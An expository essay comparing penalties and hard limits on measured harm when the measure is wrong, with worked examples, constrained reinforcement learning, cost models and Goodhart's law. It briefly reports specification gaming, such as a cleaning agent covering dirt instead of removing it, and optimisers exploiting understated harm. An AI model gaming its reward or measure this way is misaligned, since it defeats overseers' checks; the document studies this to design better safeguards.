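# Penalties and limits on measured harm: what happens when the measure is wrong

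## What a penalty and a limit act on

Penalties and limits are the two standard ways to restrain a system that searches for the best option according to a stated objective. A penalty counts against an option for each unit of harm it causes, so the system chooses a harmful option only if its benefit outweighs the penalty. A limit rules out every option whose harm exceeds a set level, whatever the benefit. Governments apply both to factories, through pollution taxes and emission standards, and engineers apply both to machine-learning systems. In each case, the penalty or limit applies to a measurement, such as a meter reading, a count or a score, which is usually not the harm itself.

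The word optimiser covers any process that searches for the option scoring highest on a stated objective. One example is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that a computer has learned by trial, error and reward. Another is a program that draws a hundred answers from a language model and keeps the one with the top score. True harm, written H, is the harm the designer cares about, and nobody can read it off directly. The measure, M, is the observable quantity that stands in for true harm; much of the literature calls it a proxy. The gap is true harm minus the measure, H − M, for a given option, so a positive gap means that the measure understates the harm. (The subtraction presumes a common scale. A raw count of events first needs converting into units of harm.)

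An impact score measures how much an agent changes its surroundings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes two versions: relative reachability, which tracks whether the agent could still reach certain states, and attainable utility, which tracks whether it could still achieve goals other than its own. Existing scores need the agent to observe the state of the world, and they apply mainly to simple settings such as grid worlds, which are toy environments laid out like a board game. If the state description omits an object and the agent breaks it, the score may not change, leaving all of that harm unmeasured.

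Resource counts are cruder but much easier to obtain. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a benchmark of misaligned behaviour in language-model agents, sets a strict budget of tool calls (uses of outside programs, such as a search engine or a file editor) and a cap on retries in its test runs. Reading a file adds as much to a count of tool calls as deleting a customer database, since each is one call.

A classifier score comes from a model trained to recognise harmful content. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers, the Gemini programming interface blocks text based on the probability that it is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. In the guide's example, a sentence in which a robot punches somebody might have a higher probability of being unsafe than one in which it slashes somebody, though a reader might think the slashing more severe. The filters described in Google's *Safety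 and content filters*, which covers the company's cloud platform, score each category of harm for both probability and severity. Scoring severity removes one source of the gap between the score and the harm, though the severity score is itself an estimate.

### The two problems and the base example

Let x stand for an option and U(x) for its benefit. Under a penalty the optimiser solves

maximise U(x) − λM(x),

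where the penalty weight λ (lambda) is the charge for each unit of the measure. Under a limit it solves

maximise U(x) subject to M(x) ≤ b,

where b is the ceiling, also called a cap or a hard constraint. H appears in neither line. Whatever a penalty or a limit does to true harm, it does through M.

Suppose an option is an amount x ≥ 0 of some activity, with benefit U(x) = 10x − x²/2 and true harm H = x. The first units add nearly 10 each to the benefit, later units add less, and benefit peaks at x = 10. An unrestrained optimiser therefore picks x = 10, for a benefit of 50 and a harm of 10. Suppose also that the measure is perfect, so M = H = x. A penalty with λ = 6 changes the objective to 4x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 4. A limit of b = 4 also leads to x = 4, because benefit is still rising when x reaches the limit. In both cases the benefit is 32 and the harm is 4.

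The multiplier of a limit is the penalty weight that would produce the same choice. It equals the slope of the benefit curve at the ceiling, which in this example is 10 − b for any b up to 10, so a ceiling of 4 has a multiplier of 6. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, describes the multiplier as a shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable benefit rises as the limit loosens. Raising the ceiling from 4 to 4.1 increases the benefit from 32 to 32.595, or just under 6 per unit. A ceiling of 12 does not bind, because the optimiser stops at 10 anyway, so its multiplier is zero.

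### When the two are interchangeable

An option that is best under a penalty is always also best under some limit. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) showed this for any set of options and any functions on it. If the limit is set at the measured harm of the option that scores highest under the penalty, any option with more benefit must exceed that limit. Otherwise it would have more benefit and no more measured harm, so it would have scored higher under the penalty.

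Guaranteeing that a limit has an equivalent penalty weight takes further assumptions, usually convexity. A set of options is convex when every blend of two options in the set is also in the set. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, and concave when the line never rises above it. The problem is convex when the options form a convex set, the measure is convex and the benefit is concave. Roughly, this means that intermediate options exist, benefit has diminishing returns, and each further step adds at least as much measured harm as the last. The base example meets these conditions.

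Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, that given convexity and a known multiplier, the best choice under the limit is also a best choice under the penalty. It is the only best choice under the penalty if the benefit curve has no straight stretches. If benefit were 6x, a penalty of 6 would give every x a score of zero, so no x would be better than another, whereas a limit of 4 would still give x = 4. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* calls the same equivalence in economics a "formal identity" under complete knowledge.

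The knowledge condition is demanding. Setting a penalty of λ = 6 to get x = 4 requires knowing the slope of the benefit curve at x = 4, but setting a limit of b = 4 does not. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and keeping off lava 99% of the time. They tried 49 pairs of penalty weights, and only two produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well.

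### Choices that no penalty weight produces

Without convexity the equivalence can fail even for a designer who knows everything. Take three options and a perfect measure of harm:

| Option | Harm | Benefit | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

A limit of b = 1 selects B, but no penalty weight λ does. B beats A only when λ is below 3, and it beats C only when λ is above 7. As λ rises past 5, the choice switches directly from C to A.

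If we plot the options with harm on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical, the penalty chooses the first point that a ruler of slope λ touches when lowered from above. B lies below the line from A to C, so the ruler never touches it first, whatever its slope. Ramirez and colleagues give the general rule that a fixed penalty can reach only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the taut outline around the curve.

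Such dents also occur when the options form a continuous range. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues adapt from earlier work, x runs from 0 to π/2, the optimiser minimises cos x, and the limit applies to sin x. A limit of 0.5 gives x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. Any penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, the same result as no penalty. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the objective is at its worst.

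It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Everett's abstract reports that multipliers succeed "in a surprising fraction of cases". But Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) write in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* that suitable multipliers do not exist for many problems of practical interest, though some weight may come close enough to be useful. Close approximations are most likely when many options lie near the outline, because some weight then selects an option near the target.

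Choosing between options at random can fill a dent. An optimiser that tosses a fair coin between A and C has an expected harm of 1 and an expected benefit of 5, which beats B's benefit of 3. Brooks and Geoffrion suggest reading their own method this way, as assigning probabilities to the options instead of choosing one. But the harm of 1 is now an average. Half the time the harm is 2, twice the ceiling, and whether a designer can accept that depends on whether less harm on some occasions makes up for more on others.

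### Limits over time: the constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of learning under a limit works with averages of just this kind. In a Markov decision process an agent moves through states by choosing actions. The current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, and each step pays a reward. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a ceiling on the expected total. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected total cost, usually with later steps counting for less. The problem is then

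maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

Expected total cost plays the part of the measure M. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual multiplier form:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, the term λb is constant and does not affect the choice of policy, so the inner problem is an ordinary penalty. The outer problem is to find the weight that matches the limit, which is why many training algorithms adjust λ during training. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, but adding constraints means the search has to include randomised policies, as Roy and colleagues note. The coin toss between A and C is a one-step example of why they are needed.

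Randomisation does not fully restore the equivalence, because a penalty can leave several policies tied. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. Suppose the requirements are replaced by a reward for each step in a region, with a step at the base worth 1. If one region earns more than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the second. If both earn the same amount below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If both earn the same amount above 1, it settles permanently in one of them. If both earn exactly 1, all policies tie. No fixed rewards make the solution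 to the constrained problem the only optimal policy, even though that problem and its multiplier form have the same optimal value.

### Errors in the harm and errors in the benefit

An optimiser can work from a wrong measure of harm or a wrong measure of benefit, and the two faults have different effects. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deals with a wrong measure of benefit. Its agent learns from a stand-in for cleanliness, which it can raise without improving the true objective by covering dirt, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. The paper addresses this flaw in the reward by penalising exactly those two behaviours as harms, with a fixed weight. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) deals with a wrong measure of harm.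 It traces many of the limit violations during training to underestimates of future cost.

In the base example, suppose M still equals H but the optimiser uses an inflated benefit of 12x − x²/2. The limit of 4 still gives x = 4, but the penalty of 6 now gives x = 6, which is 50% more harm. An inflated benefit can therefore raise true harm under a penalty, but it cannot push true harm past a limit as long as M is correct. If M is wrong, a limit on M no longer guarantees that true harm stays within the limit.

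Ramirez and colleagues argue for limits on the grounds that outsiders can check a stated level, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. This seems right, but outsiders can check only whether M ≤ b, and a model can satisfy that while H is well above b. Many measures of harm are also proxies with no clear threshold, and Ramirez and colleagues allow that penalties may suit such proxies, since a hard limit would be sharper than the problem warrants.

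### Graceful degradation

Graceful degradation means that true harm rises slowly and without jumps as the measure's error grows. It is the standard for comparing a penalty with a limit when the measure is wrong. Research on algorithms that rely on fallible predictions uses a closely related property, which Benomar and Perchet (2025) call smoothness in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. They call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error can reduce its performance to the worst case.

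One of Benomar and Perchet's examples is a search for a target on an infinite line, with a prediction of where it lies. At one setting of a known algorithm, a searcher with a perfect prediction walks at most three times the distance to the target. If the prediction is slightly too short, the searcher turns back just before the target, explores the other side and returns, and the total can approach nine times the distance. A prediction that is slightly too long adds only a little to the walk. Benomar and Perchet remove this sudden increase by stretching the prediction by a random amount. With a moderate stretch, however, the guarantee for a perfect prediction weakens from three times the distance to four, on average.

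*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two cautions that also apply here. First, a smooth guarantee may not be bounded. Losses can rise gradually with the error and never level off, so a smooth guarantee does not replace a worst-case bound. Second, two curves of loss against error are comparable only if both define error the same way. A fair comparison of a penalty and a limit also needs a common starting point. The base example provides one, because λ = 6 and b = 4 agree exactly when the measure is perfect.

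Options A, B and C show how a small measurement error can cause a jump in harm under either a penalty or a limit. With a penalty of λ = 5.1 and a perfect measure, the optimiser picks A, and harm is 0. If the measure puts C's harm at 1.95 instead of 2, an error of 2.5%, C's score rises just above zero and the optimiser picks C, so true harm rises from 0 to 2. With a limit of b = 1.98, the same error brings C under the limit, and true harm rises from 1 to 2. With b = 1, the error changes nothing, because C's measured harm is still far above the limit.

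## How each kind of measurement error passes through a penalty and through a limit

A penalty acts through the slope of the measure and a limit through its level. Under a penalty, the optimiser increases an activity until one more unit adds as much to the charge as to the benefit. In the base example, where U(x) = 10x − x²/2, it stops where

10 − x = λM′(x).

Here M′(x) is the slope of the measure, the amount by which the reading rises for each extra unit of x. Under a binding limit, the optimiser stops where

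M(x) = b.

Adding a constant to every reading doesn't change the slope, so the choice under a penalty stays the same, but the reading reaches the ceiling b at a different point. If a rising measure is instead correct at the ceiling but has the wrong slope, the limit gives the intended choice and the penalty does not.

The table shows the choice of x under the penalty of λ = 6 and under the limit of b = 4 for several measurement errors. True harm equals x in every row, so the chosen x is also the true harm.

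| Case | Measure M | x under the penalty | x under the limit | Benefit under the penalty | Benefit under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | x | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Constant under-reading | max(0, x − 2) | 4 | 6 | 32 | 42 |
| Constant over-reading | x + 2 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 18 |
| Halved reading | x/2 | 7 | 8 | 45.5 | 48 |
| Doubled reading | 2x | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Correct at x = 4, half the slope | 2 + x/2 | 7 | 4 | 45.5 | 32 |
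| Correct measure, marginal benefit 20 − x | x | 14 | 4 | 182 | 72 |

Neither instrument is better in every case. The penalty is better when the reading is off by a constant in either direction, since it keeps x at the intended 4. The limit is better when only the slope is wrong, and when the benefit grows but harm is supposed to stay at 4. When the reading is halved, the penalty allows one unit less harm than the limit. When the reading is doubled, both instruments are too strict, but the limit preserves some of the benefit. These results are for one benefit curve, and a different curve can reverse the ranking for errors of scale.

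### Errors in the level

If the meter misses the first two units of harm, the penalty still adds a charge of 6 for each unit after that. The optimiser therefore still stops at 4 units, and only its total charge changes, falling from 24 to 12. Under the limit, the optimiser causes 6 units of harm, the two that the meter misses plus the four that it records.

The penalty stops protecting if the meter misses the first c units and c is more than 4. The optimiser then goes to x = c, because nothing up to that point is penalised. With c = 5, x is 5 under the penalty and 9 under the limit.

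Constant over-reading leaves the penalty's choice unchanged only if the constant applies to every option, including doing nothing. With M = x + 2, doing nothing scores −12 and x = 4 scores −4, so the optimiser still picks 4. But if the measure reads zero when the system is idle and the extra 2 appears as soon as it acts, doing nothing scores 0, which beats −4, so the optimiser does nothing. Under the limit, it still picks x = 2.

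Limits have their own protection, which works even if the shape of the error is unknown. True harm is the measure plus the gap, so under a limit of b it cannot exceed b plus the gap at the chosen option. If b is 4 and the gap is never more than 0.1, true harm is at most 4.1, whatever the benefit curve looks like.

A penalty has no such direct guarantee. Suppose a meter reads 0.1 too high everywhere except at x = 5.5, where it reads 0.1 too low. Under the penalty, x = 4 scores 32 − 6 × 4.1 = 7.4 and x = 5.5 scores 39.875 − 6 × 5.4 = 7.475, so the optimiser picks 5.5. Under the limit, it picks 3.9. Every reading is within 0.1 of the truth, but the penalty's choice depends on the differences between readings, and from x = 4 to x = 5.5 the reading rises by 1.3 instead of 1.5. This is close to the worst case for the base example, where errors of up to 0.1 can move the penalty's choice by at most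 about 1.55. Random errors make some options look less harmful than they are relative to others, and a search through many options tends to find them.

Errors of level are a practical problem for cost models, which predict how harmful an output is. Developers often train these models on comparisons. People pick the more harmful of two outputs, and training adjusts the scores to predict their choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard version of this method, the predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that for reward models, which are trained in the same way, adding a constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A designer therefore cannot learn from comparisons where to put a ceiling. A penalty does not require that information, because adding a constant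 to every score does not change the penalty's slope.

The same paper shows that comparisons can leave the scale undetermined too, if the model also has to learn how noisy the judgements are. This is a problem for the penalty as well, because doubling all the scores doubles the effective penalty weight.

One remedy is to fix the zero point with a second kind of label. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that trains a language model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, adds safe or unsafe labels to the comparisons, so that a positive cost is supposed to mean unsafe. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example with about five responses in which a response labelled safe still gets a cost of about 0.1, because the comparisons that rank it as more harmful than a very safe response outweigh its label. A limit of zero would then reject this safe response.

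A cost model can also underestimate costs while ranking every run correctly. Suppose four runs of a robot have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 9, which average 3. A model that scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3 ranks them correctly, but its average is 1.5, so the runs would pass a limit of 2 on average cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley–Terry models tend to make this mistake. These models tend to infer a symmetric spread of costs, but real costs often have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. For instance, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon afterwards.

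This error varies between runs, so it affects a penalty. In the four-run example, the score rises by 1 from the third run to the fourth, while the true harm rises by 7. A penalty based on the score would be far too small for the worst run.

### Errors in the scale

When the reading is s times the true harm, both its level and its slope are wrong. The penalty gives x = 10 − 6s and the limit gives x = 4/s, with x kept between 0 and 10 in both cases. For a penalty, multiplying the reading by s has the same effect as multiplying λ by s.

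Training experiments show the same dependence. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trained an agent to explore as evenly as possible while avoiding holes. When the researchers lowered the cost of a hole, they needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows how narrow the range of workable weights can be. In Ant-Circle, a simulated task, agents trained with a weight of 1 ran up massive costs, while agents trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. A fivefold error in the scale of the cost would have been enough to turn one result into the other. This is only one task, but impact penalties have a similar problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer who lowers the weight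 in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

According to Ramirez and colleagues, one advantage of limits is that a ceiling has the same units as the quantity it restricts, whereas a penalty weight has no meaning on its own. This makes a ceiling easier to choose and to reuse on a new task. But having the same units doesn't help if the measure's scale is wrong. If the measure reads half the true harm, a ceiling of 4 allows true harm of up to 8.

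It is tempting to conclude from the table that under-reading by a constant factor always favours the penalty, but for small errors in the base example it favours the limit:

| Reading as a share of true harm | x under the penalty | x under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 | 4.44 |
| 70% | 5.8 | 5.71 |
| 67% (two thirds) | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 10 |

At 40% the limit no longer binds, so the optimiser does what it would have done with no restraint. The penalty still has some effect, which disappears only when the reading falls to zero.

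Whether a small error moves the choice further under the penalty or the limit depends on how quickly the marginal benefit falls. If it falls by c for each unit of x, a small fractional error e moves the choice by about 6e/c under the penalty and about 4e under the limit. In the base example c is 1, so the choice moves further under the penalty. If the marginal benefit is instead 18 − 3x, it falls three times as fast and still gives x = 4 at λ = 6. A reading that is 10% too low then moves the choice to 4.2 under the penalty and 4.44 under the limit.

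*A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, an advocacy page, argues that accurate measurement matters far more for limits on emissions than for taxes on them. In its example, a 30% underestimate could offset ten years of emissions growth under a limit but would only reduce a tax's revenue by 30%. But taxing only 70% of emissions also weakens the incentive to cut them, so lost revenue is the wrong thing to count. In the base example, a 30% underestimate leads to nearly the same harm under a tax (5.8) as under a limit (5.71). With the steeper curve, the harm is 4.6 under a tax and still 5.71 under a limit, so the page's conclusion is right for emitters who respond weakly to a price, but not in general.

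Over-reading is less dangerous, but it can eliminate the whole benefit. Once the reading reaches five thirds of the true harm, the penalty stops the activity entirely, while the limit only reduces it to 4/s.

The negligence rule in accident law is a kind of limit that can withstand large errors of scale. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares it with strict liability. Under strict liability, people who cause an accident always pay for the harm. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a legal standard requires. In the base example, a negligence rule would charge nothing up to x = 4 and 6x for any x above 4. Suppose a court correctly determines whether x exceeds 4 but records only half of the harm, so it charges 3x. The best choice above the standard is then x = 7, which is worth 45.5 − 21 = 24.5. Staying at 4 is worth 32, so it remains the best choice despite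 the error. Under strict liability, the same error would lead to x = 7.

Under the negligence rule, the choice stays at 4 until the court records less than a third of the harm, and then it jumps to 8. The rule therefore fails the test of graceful degradation, even though it withstands errors that would have changed the choice a lot under an ordinary penalty. It also depends on the court setting the standard in the right place, which is again a matter of level.

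### When the benefit grows

Real growth in the benefit, like an overestimate of it, raises harm under a fixed penalty but not under a binding limit. When the marginal benefit rises from 10 − x to 20 − x, x rises from 4 to 14 under a penalty weight of 6, and keeping it at 4 would take a weight of 16. *Prices versus quantities*, a chapter on climate policy that shares its name with Weitzman's paper, describes how a tax fixes the price of emissions and lets their quantity vary, while a cap does the reverse. In this example, a limit of 4 keeps x at 4, and the limit's multiplier, its implied price, rises from 6 to 16.

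Whether x = 14 is a failure depends on what the penalty was for. If the new benefit is real and each unit of harm is as bad as losing 6 units of benefit, the penalty has worked as intended. Benefit minus harm is then 182 − 84 = 98, compared with 72 − 24 = 48 under the limit. The limit is better if the rise in benefit is an error and the real benefit is still 10x − x²/2. In that case, x = 14 yields a real benefit of 42 and harm equivalent to 84, a net loss of 42, whereas the limit still yields a net gain of 8. The limit is also better if harm above 4 is much worse per unit than harm below it, since a penalty of 6 per unit is then too low for the extra units.

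Under a penalty, a larger benefit and an under-reading of the harm can lead to the same choice, because only the ratio of benefit to measured harm matters. Doubling the whole benefit, to 20x − x², gives x = 7, and so does halving the reading. Under a limit of 4, however, doubling the benefit gives x = 4, while halving the reading gives x = 8.

In machine learning, this means a fixed penalty can weaken without anyone changing it. A developer might scale up the reward, or move the agent to a task where the same risky action earns more. The agent might also get better at its task, and so gain more from each unit of harm.

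### Harm that the measure leaves out

In all these cases, the optimiser had only one activity to adjust. Often it has another way to get the same benefit, which the measure may miss entirely. For instance, if a developer penalises an agent for each tool call, the agent could do more work in each call.

Let x be the measured activity and y the unmeasured one. The benefit is

10(x + y) − (x + y)²/2 − ky²/2.

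The two activities are substitutes, because the main part of the benefit depends only on their total. The last term is the benefit lost by using y instead of x, and a larger k makes y a poorer substitute. The measure is M = x and true harm is H = x + wy, where w is the harm from each unit of y. The penalty weight is still 6 and the ceiling is still 4. The numbers are illustrative.

| k | Restraint | Choice (x, y) | True harm | Harm if w = 1 | Harm if w = 3 | Harm if w = 5 |
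|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Penalty | (0, 5) | 5w | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 | Limit | (4, 3) | 4 + 3w | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| 3 | None | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Penalty | (2, 2) | 2 + 2w | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | Limit | (4, 1.5) | 4 + 1.5w | 5.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

With k = 1, the penalty leads to less harm than the limit when w is below 2 and more when w is above 2. With k = 3, the ranking reverses at w = 4. In both cases, the penalty pushes more activity into y, which is unmeasured, but it also cuts x by more than the limit does. Which effect is larger depends on how harmful y is.

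The turning point is always w = 1 + k. Neither the penalty nor the limit applies to y, so for any given x the optimiser picks the y that maximises the benefit, which is y = (10 − x)/(1 + k). Each unit cut from x therefore adds 1/(1 + k) units of y. The cut removes 1 unit of harm and the added y creates w/(1 + k) units, so cutting x reduces true harm only if w is less than 1 + k.

The limit's advantage is weak when w is large. With k = 1 and w = 3, harm is 13 units under the limit and 15 under the penalty, but only 10 with no restraint at all. In this example, the limit does less harm than the penalty only where both do more harm than leaving the optimiser alone, and only because it restrains x less.

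The penalty is stricter here because nobody adjusted its weight when y became available. The optimiser can now substitute y for x, so it loses less by giving up a unit of x, and a penalty weight of 6 has more effect than its designer intended. For k = 1, the limit's multiplier falls from 6 to 3, and a penalty weight of 3 would give the same result as the limit, (4, 3).

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in pay, where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. Stronger incentives for one task draw effort away from the others. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance.

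By the same reasoning, if each unit of true harm counts as a loss of 6, the best penalty weight in the example is 6 × (1 − w/(1 + k)), because cutting a unit of x adds w/(1 + k) units of harm through y. When k = 1, the best weight is 3 for w = 1 and zero for w = 2. By this standard, the limit is better than the penalty of 6 when k = 1 and w = 1. The limit leads to more harm (7 units compared with 5), but the penalty gives up too much benefit for the reduction.

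Holmstrom and Milgrom also write that constraints are substitutes for incentives when performance is hard to assess. The constraints they mean apply to competing activities, such as private business on company time, so their point doesn't support the limit on x. The equivalent here would be a ban on y, which would require only a way to detect whether any y is happening. With y gone, both instruments would give x = 4 again.

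If y rose and fell with x instead of replacing it, cutting x would also cut y, and the stricter instrument would result in less harm whatever the value of w. A designer who suspects unmeasured harm therefore needs to know whether it comes from an activity that replaces the measured one or from one that accompanies it.

Sometimes the measure covers the activity but misses what makes it harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of its waste, whether the waste is toxic or harmless. They argue that no penalty weight solves the problem, because the system shuts the plant down if the weight is high and risks toxic releases if it is low. A limit on mass can't distinguish the two kinds of waste either, but it can favour the toxic kind less. Suppose one reaction releases 1 tonne of toxic waste and another releases 3 tonnes of harmless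 waste, with equal output. The system will choose the toxic reaction under any mass penalty that leaves the plant running, and also under a limit of 2 tonnes. A limit of 4 tonnes permits both reactions and gives the system no reason to prefer either, because a limit doesn't penalise waste below it.

In Shavell's comparison of liability rules, strict liability gives drivers the right incentives both to take care and to limit how much they drive, because it charges for the harm itself. Courts cannot easily observe how often a driver checks the mirror, so they cannot write it into a standard of care. The standard also usually leaves out how much people drive, so a driver who meets it has no reason to drive less. Strict liability has this advantage because it targets harm instead of a list of behaviours, and a limit on harm can have the same advantage. In the example, a charge of 6 on the full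 harm x + wy gives (4, 0) for any w of at least 1, and a ceiling of 4 on the same quantity gives (4, 0) as well.

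## How optimisation finds the errors in a measure

Most of the errors considered so far were regular, such as the meter missing the first two units or reading half the true harm everywhere. Many measures also err irregularly, reading too high for some options and too low for others, with errors that average zero. The optimiser favours options with low readings, which tend to be the ones whose harm the measure understates. If it picked options at random, these errors would do little damage.

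*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the standard illustration. Three alternatives all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation (SD) 1, then picks the alternative with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high. The overestimate shrinks when the true values differ, because errors then affect the choice less often. A published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when the true values are one SD apart and 0.07 when they are three SDs apart, both larger than the figures first published.

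### Two cases with normally distributed errors

Suppose an option's true harm is two SDs above a limit. It passes only if the measure understates its harm by at least two SDs, which happens 2.3% of the time. But with 100 such options and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If these options have more benefit than any safe one, the optimiser will pick one of those that pass. A program that redraws answers until one passes a harm filter works in much the same way.

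The optimiser can end up further over the limit if more harmful options also have more benefit. Suppose there are 100 options at each of two, three and four SDs above the limit. The chance that at least one passes is 90% at two SDs, 13% at three and 0.3% at four, so the optimiser usually ends up two SDs over. With 10,000 options at each level, at least one at three SDs almost certainly passes, and the chance at four SDs rises to 27%.

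If 100 options have equal true harm and equal benefit, an optimiser penalised for measured harm picks the one with the lowest reading, which is on average about 2.5 SDs below the true harm. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the average of the largest of n normal draws as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. This gives 1.5 SDs for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.8 for 10,000. Very large errors are rare under a normal distribution, so searching 10,000 options instead of 100 adds only about 1.3 SDs.

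In that case the error causes no extra harm, because all the options are equally harmful. It does cause extra harm when the optimiser chooses between a safe option, correctly measured, and 100 options whose true harm is two SDs higher. Suppose the extra benefit of each harmful option equals the penalty on one SD of harm. With a perfect measure, the optimiser would reject them all. With a noisy measure, it prefers a harmful option to the safe one if the measure understates that option's harm by more than one SD. Each has a 16% chance of this, so the optimiser almost certainly chooses one of them. Under a limit set at the safe option's harm, a harmful option would be allowed only if the measure understated its harm by two SDs, however large its benefit. The chance that at least one would be allowed is 90%, as before.

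These figures depend on the errors being independent. If the measure is wrong by the same amount for every option, the lowest of 100 readings is no further from the truth than the others. The chance that any of the 100 harmful options passes the limit falls back to 2.3%, but if one passes, they all do.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of selection in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions. The system scores each new version on a small set of test questions and keeps it if it beats the current one. The final version's score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These errors were in the measure of benefit, but selection works the same way on errors in a measure of harm.

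The problem is worse because most of the rewrites after the first were harmful, and a harmful change passes only when a favourable error hides the loss. Hu and Tang calculate that if a change lowers true performance by one SD of the error, the average error among accepted changes is 1.53 SDs. For options two SDs over a limit, the same formula gives an average understatement of 2.37 SDs among those that pass.

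Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh data doesn't help when the measure has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with a treatment whose level runs from 0 to 1. A simple model fitted to randomised data can be accurate on average over all levels, but at the level that optimisation selects, the true outcome is zero and none of the predicted benefit is real.

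Under a limit, errors in the measure do no damage if every unacceptable option is too far over the limit for those errors to let it pass. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) tested a rule for choosing a series of interventions whose cost must stay within a budget with high probability. Random errors of up to 30% caused no violations. A modest bias changed the chosen strategy, but the new one was still within the true limit. Violations rose only once the bias made the rule accept an unacceptable strategy.

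### Goodhart's law and the tail of the error

This kind of failure is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error).

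In their setting, each option has a true value G and a score S = G + ξ, where ξ (xi) is an error independent of G. They keep only the fraction α of options with the highest scores and ask what happens to the true value of those options as α shrinks. To apply this to harm, let G be minus the true harm H and S be minus the reading M, so that ξ is the gap H − M. Keeping the top fraction α is the same as setting a limit that only that fraction of the options can meet, so a smaller α means a stricter limit.

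| True value | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, and its correlation with the score falls to zero very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | True value levels off, and the correlation reaches zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average of all options, and the correlation turns negative |
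| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the true value | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail than the true value | The correlation turns negative |

Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x, such as 1/x³, so very large errors are fairly common. The correlation turns negative because an option with a low true value needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and power-law errors that large tend to overshoot it by more, so the worst of the options kept tend to have the best scores. For a limit on measured harm, this means that making the limit stricter would at first reduce the true harm of the accepted options, but beyond some point would increase it.

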